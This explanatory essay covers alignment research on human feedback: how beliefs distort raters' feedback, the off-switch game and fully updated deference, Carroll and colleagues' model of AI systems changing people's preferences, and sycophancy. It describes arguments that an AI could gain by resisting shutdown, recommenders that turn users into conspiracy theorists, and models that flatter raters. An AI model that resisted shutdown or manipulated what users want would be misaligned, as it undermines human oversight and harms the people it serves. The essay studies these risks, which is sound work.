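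In a simulation, the researchers trained agents to cross a grid with cliffs, using feedback from simulated people. Some agents moved at random part of the time, and the simulated people could be right or wrong about how often. When half of an agent's moves were random, it scored an average of −7.36 with feedback that took this into account and −8.45 with feedback that assumed perfect control. Underestimating an agent did more harm than overestimating it. An agent with perfect control scored 7.92 when the simulated people knew this and 3.47 when they thought half its moves were random. But an agent with 10% random moves did better with feedback that assumed perfect control, scoring 3.11, than with feedback that assumed the true rate, scoring 1.47.

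Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their feedback. They recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

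People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study is good evidence that beliefs can influence feedback, but weaker evidence that a short video will correct a belief people already hold.

The researchers advise developers to tell people about a system's known limits, or to alternate between collecting feedback and training, showing people the latest version each time. Regular updates should keep people's beliefs about the system from becoming badly outdated. They do not fully solve the cliff problem, though, because the ideal feedback depends on how well the system will drive when training ends, and the latest version shows only how well it drives now.

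### People who know they are teaching

The participants in these studies knew they were giving feedback. AI systems also learn from ordinary behaviour, and people may behave differently once they know this. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

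In the first experiment, people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and did not tell 103 others this. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $3 or less (p = 0.01), but treated fair offers no differently. Rejecting an unfair offer could lose them only 15 cents at most, because their bonus was 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round. In a second experiment, people still rejected more unfair offers when they were told that only others would meet the AI they were training.

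Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern across five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they played again, even though the researchers had told them their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

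Kool thinks the experiment may simply have brought out these people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, rather than a generous wish to teach the AI, though the researchers had not asked about motives (Washington University in St. Louis, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*). To examine this, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had people train an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Anyone who expected to make those proposals could profit by accepting low offers, which paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. People rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

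These results complicate Shah's hope that overseers will teach caution by being cautious. People seem willing to model good behaviour for an AI. But a system that treats their choices as ordinary preferences will overestimate how often they reject unfair offers when no AI is learning from them. The system has to distinguish between choices that show what people normally do and choices that show what they think should be done.

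In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let people choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how. Most agreed to the training, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read, the two groups may have differed to begin with. Either way, the resulting data mixes two kinds of behaviour, and a consent form does not show which kind each person's data reflects.

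### Raters and debate judges

Training people to express their preferences helps only if they have preferences in the first place. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the people who rate language models' responses often have none. Some answer without holding an opinion, some form one on the spot from available cues, and some understand the question differently from other raters. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may still have real preferences, but a result this sensitive to the choice of raters is a poor guide to what people in general want.

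Developers could look for such problems by checking how far raters agree, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of their methods sections reported no measure of agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions and outside pressures may also change a rater's state for long enough to distort their answers. This is still a hypothesis, but the tired participants in the spaceship game give some reason to test it. If it is right, training raters for longer could make their feedback worse.

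Debate judges are harder to train than the people in the delivery game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could mark each practice answer right or wrong because they had set the points themselves. Judges could practise the same way on questions with known answers. But debate is meant to help people judge questions whose answers they cannot check themselves, and doing well in practice would not guarantee that they judge those questions well.

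## What happens when people's preferences change along the way

Even if a person gives perfect feedback and the AI system interprets it correctly, the person may later want something else. Shah deals with this problem in his earlier post "Human-AI Interaction".

### Why a fixed plan is not enough

Shah asks readers to imagine programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors. In principle, a programmer who could predict the weather, the movements of every other car and the friction of every stretch of road could work out each turn of the wheel in advance. In practice, small errors in the predictions would build up. A car with sensors can detect that it is drifting and steer back.

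Control theory is the mathematical study of such systems. For many movement tasks, engineers can use it to prove that a controller with sensors will reach its goal even if an opponent keeps pushing the vehicle, as long as the force of the pushes is limited. Without sensors, this guarantee is usually impossible, because almost any fixed plan will fail under some pattern of pushes.

Ambitious value learning is like the car without sensors, because its single utility function has to cover every future situation. Changes in human values are like the unpredictable pushes on the car. Shah therefore concludes that a system using narrow value learning needs new information about what people want if it acts on its own for a long time.

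A system could, for example, consult a simulation of idealised people instead of having real people correct it every few moments. But Shah points out that the simulated people's feedback would be less useful unless they went through experiences like those of real people.

### Keeping the learning process running

An AI system might have a reason to block feedback, whereas the car has no reason to switch off its sensors. Suppose a travel assistant currently estimates that its user, Alice, loves luxury hotels. If she corrects it, it will book cheaper hotels, which score badly by the current estimate. An assistant that only maximises its score by that estimate therefore has a reason to block the correction.

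Reward uncertainty removes this reason, at least for a while. In an example from Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the hotel's value to her is spread evenly from −40 to +60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and not booking is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, Alice can refuse whenever the value is negative. This raises the average to 18, so an assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences gains 8 points by asking.

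Shah applies the same reasoning to a person who can turn a machine off, a case known as the off-switch game. The reasoning depends on the person being fairly reliable. If Alice gave the wrong answer with probability p, asking her would be worth 18 − 26p, so the assistant would do better to book without asking if it expected her to be wrong more than about 31% of the time.

A well-known objection is that the uncertainty will run out. The 8 points come entirely from Alice knowing something the assistant does not. If the assistant could learn her preference from her old messages, it would get the same 18 points without giving her a veto.

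Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* generalizes the objection. An AI starts with three equally likely candidates for the true utility function and begins to act on one of them. People try to switch it off, so the AI rules that candidate out. If no compromise between the other two satisfies either one well, the AI may do better to shut down and leave the matter to people, who know which is right. But it could do better still by avoiding shutdown, finding out which candidate is right and then pursuing that one. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being turned off now.

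Whether disabling the off switch would be harmful depends on what the AI has learned. Shah accepts that an AI that had found the true reward might disable the switch simply because it knew better than people what they wanted. The danger is that the true reward may not be among those the AI considers, in which case more evidence could make it confident in a false one. People want an off switch partly in case the designers have made this mistake, so Shah thinks uncertainty about the reward is not enough.

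The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short debate on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's goal was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values.

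According to the blog, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. In simulations by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, a robot learned the opposite of what people wanted, which shows that a false assumption can lead from good evidence to a bad conclusion. The simulations do not show how likely this is in a system designed to doubt its own assumptions.

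Both sides of this debate treat the right answer as fixed. If Alice's tastes keep changing, the assistant always has more to learn, so it has a reason to keep consulting her. But it may also be able to influence how her tastes change.

### When the destination can change

Shah raises two more difficulties. One is that AI systems may ask people to judge situations too complicated for them to understand. He is optimistic about this, partly because other AI systems could help people understand the questions. He also thinks that if only such questions remain, people have probably already settled the simpler ones and avoided the worst catastrophes. The second reason assumes the hard questions come last, but one could arise early and have serious consequences.

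The other difficulty is that control theory assumes a known goal, but people don't know exactly what they want and discover it as they go along. Shah therefore argues that we also need to look after that learning process.

The comparison with the car fails here because an AI system can change what the person giving it feedback wants, while steering a car does not change where its passenger wants to go. A car rewarded for satisfying its passengers might score well by persuading them to accept a destination less than half as far away, such as Fresno.

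Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices. At each step, the system takes an action, the action affects what state the world will be in next, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. This includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

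P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

When a person's preferences change, the same action can have several scores, depending on which version of the person judges it, so designers have to decide which versions' scores count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the AI doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100.

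The table compares the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans over three or more steps. At the first step, this scores 110 points less than doing nothing, but at every later step it scores 90 more. Over only two steps, doing nothing scores higher (20 against 0). Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

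Carroll and colleagues argue that if the original Bob scored the idea far below −100 to show how much he hates it, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in response, and the two would go on outbidding each other. Adding up the scores also assumes that we can compare the satisfaction of one version of Bob with that of another, which philosophers dispute.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. Collecting new feedback might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

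Serving someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

No general formula is likely to settle such cases. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second case that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. Many people would favour the nudge but object to what happens to Bob. Any rule based only on the mathematics has to treat the two cases the same way.

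### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system. They show that each can either encourage bad influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It favours making people easier to satisfy. |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores earlier objections, and favours converting Bob even if there is only one step. |
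| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can prevent people from changing their minds, or leave them unhappy later. |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and still makes Derek a poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not affect how they change | It can leave the AI with little it is allowed to do. |
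| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | It limits what the AI can do and can still favour clickbait. |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose that version, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else. |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | It often allows the AI only to do nothing. |

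The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, takes its name from "unambiguous desirability" and Pareto efficiency, which means that no version of the person could do better without another doing worse. ParetoUD protects Bob but also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, because the tired Diana would object.

The myopic objective is appealing because a system that never looks ahead cannot plan to persuade people over time, but such a system also fails to account for the long-term harm of its influence. In the researchers' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now and makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead would account for the lost trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning length reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

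These examples are deliberately simple, and the researchers chose the numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The model also assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change. Real systems would have to learn both, so choosing an objective would not be their only problem.

### Changed answers and changed preferences

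It is hard to tell from feedback alone whether someone's preferences have changed. A person who turns down a second breakfast may simply be full. The people who favoured cautious driving after watching a simulated car crash had learned something about the car, and may have valued speed and safety just as before.

The DR-MDP does not separate these cases. In practice, its reward function is whatever a learning method would infer from the person at that time, so any change in their answers can look like a change in the reward function. Carroll and colleagues think hunger and new beliefs generally should not count as changes in what a person wants, but they doubt anyone can separate all such factors from preferences. Bob's case is ambiguous because becoming a conspiracy theorist is largely a change in belief. One way to investigate would be to correct the person's beliefs and ask again. In *Constructive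 Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report that in their earlier research, students' educational preferences changed when the mistaken beliefs behind them were corrected.

Kanwal and Tran also describe two large Facebook experiments from before chatbots became common. In one, with 689,003 people, changing what appeared in users' feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

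Both experiments changed what people saw and compared the results, so they are good evidence that a platform can affect its users, but weaker evidence that an AI system changes what people want. People can express a sadder mood without wanting anything different. Polarisation is closer to a change in values, but deactivating an account removes friends' posts and advertisements as well as the algorithm that ranks them. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. That could happen without any change in taste if the system offered everyone a narrower choice.

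Giving feedback can change a person's preferences. Psychologists have found that after choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A rater who picks one of two nearly equal responses may therefore form a new preference. However, the lasting habit that Treiman and colleagues found in people who had trained an AI need not reflect a new view of fairness.

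For language models, the clearest concern is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Researchers have documented sycophancy in language models, and Carroll and colleagues consider it consistent with their theory, though their paper does not test whether this incentive causes it. If a flattered rater still wants the truth but fails to notice that the response is false, developers can help raters check responses. But if the flattery has changed what the rater values, better fact-checking won't resolve whether the system should serve the rater's old values or the new ones.

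### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people, and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. The size of the difference at step t is Δ(t), and a system must satisfy two conditions:

- The sum of Δ(t) over all steps is no more than a total budget, B.
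- Δ(t) is never more than a maximum, δ.

Suppose we measure someone's interest in politics on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a news app, it would have stayed at 5, but the app raises it to 6 and it stays there. The difference is 1 at every step, so after ten steps the app has used 10 points of its budget. Any lasting change, including a good one, will exceed a fixed budget if the period is long enough.

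Kanwal and Tran intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so the app could make all of the allowed change in one step. Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. An app that was equally likely to raise someone's interest from a baseline of 5 to 10 or lower it to 0 would have an expected effect of zero. Designers could fix these problems by limiting the change between steps and comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

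The baseline is harder to choose. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, since education is supposed to change people. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave designers to choose the baseline, the distance measure and both limits, so their proposal is not yet a finished method.

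Another of their conditions, which the DR-MDP lacks, is that an AI system should not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. This would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist but still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, as long as it told her the truth. They also ask whether the person would endorse the whole process at the end. A successfully manipulated person might well endorse it, so this condition needs the one about beliefs to support it.

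### Adapting in both directions

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers, most published between January 2019 and January 2024. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, they argue that researchers too often treat alignment as a one-way process with a fixed target, and propose studying how to align AI with humans and humans with AI together. Aligning humans with AI means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems, and it includes the kind of training Shah wanted for overseers.

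Shen and colleagues also expect people's goals to change as AI develops. Their framework organises research on this process but does not determine which changes are acceptable. Its inclusion of criticism is important because a person who learns how a recommender system works can give it better feedback and notice when it is leading them somewhere they did not intend to go. Someone who only learns to give the expected feedback may just become easier to predict.

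Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no correct definition of the best behaviour when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic. When the wishes of friends and relatives change, people usually help them in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which wishes should count. Societies also hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no voting system can satisfy every reasonable requirement. AI systems might similarly learn to make acceptable compromises. But if a system can do nothing useful that every version of a person would accept, Carroll and colleagues suggest that its designers ask whether to build it at all.
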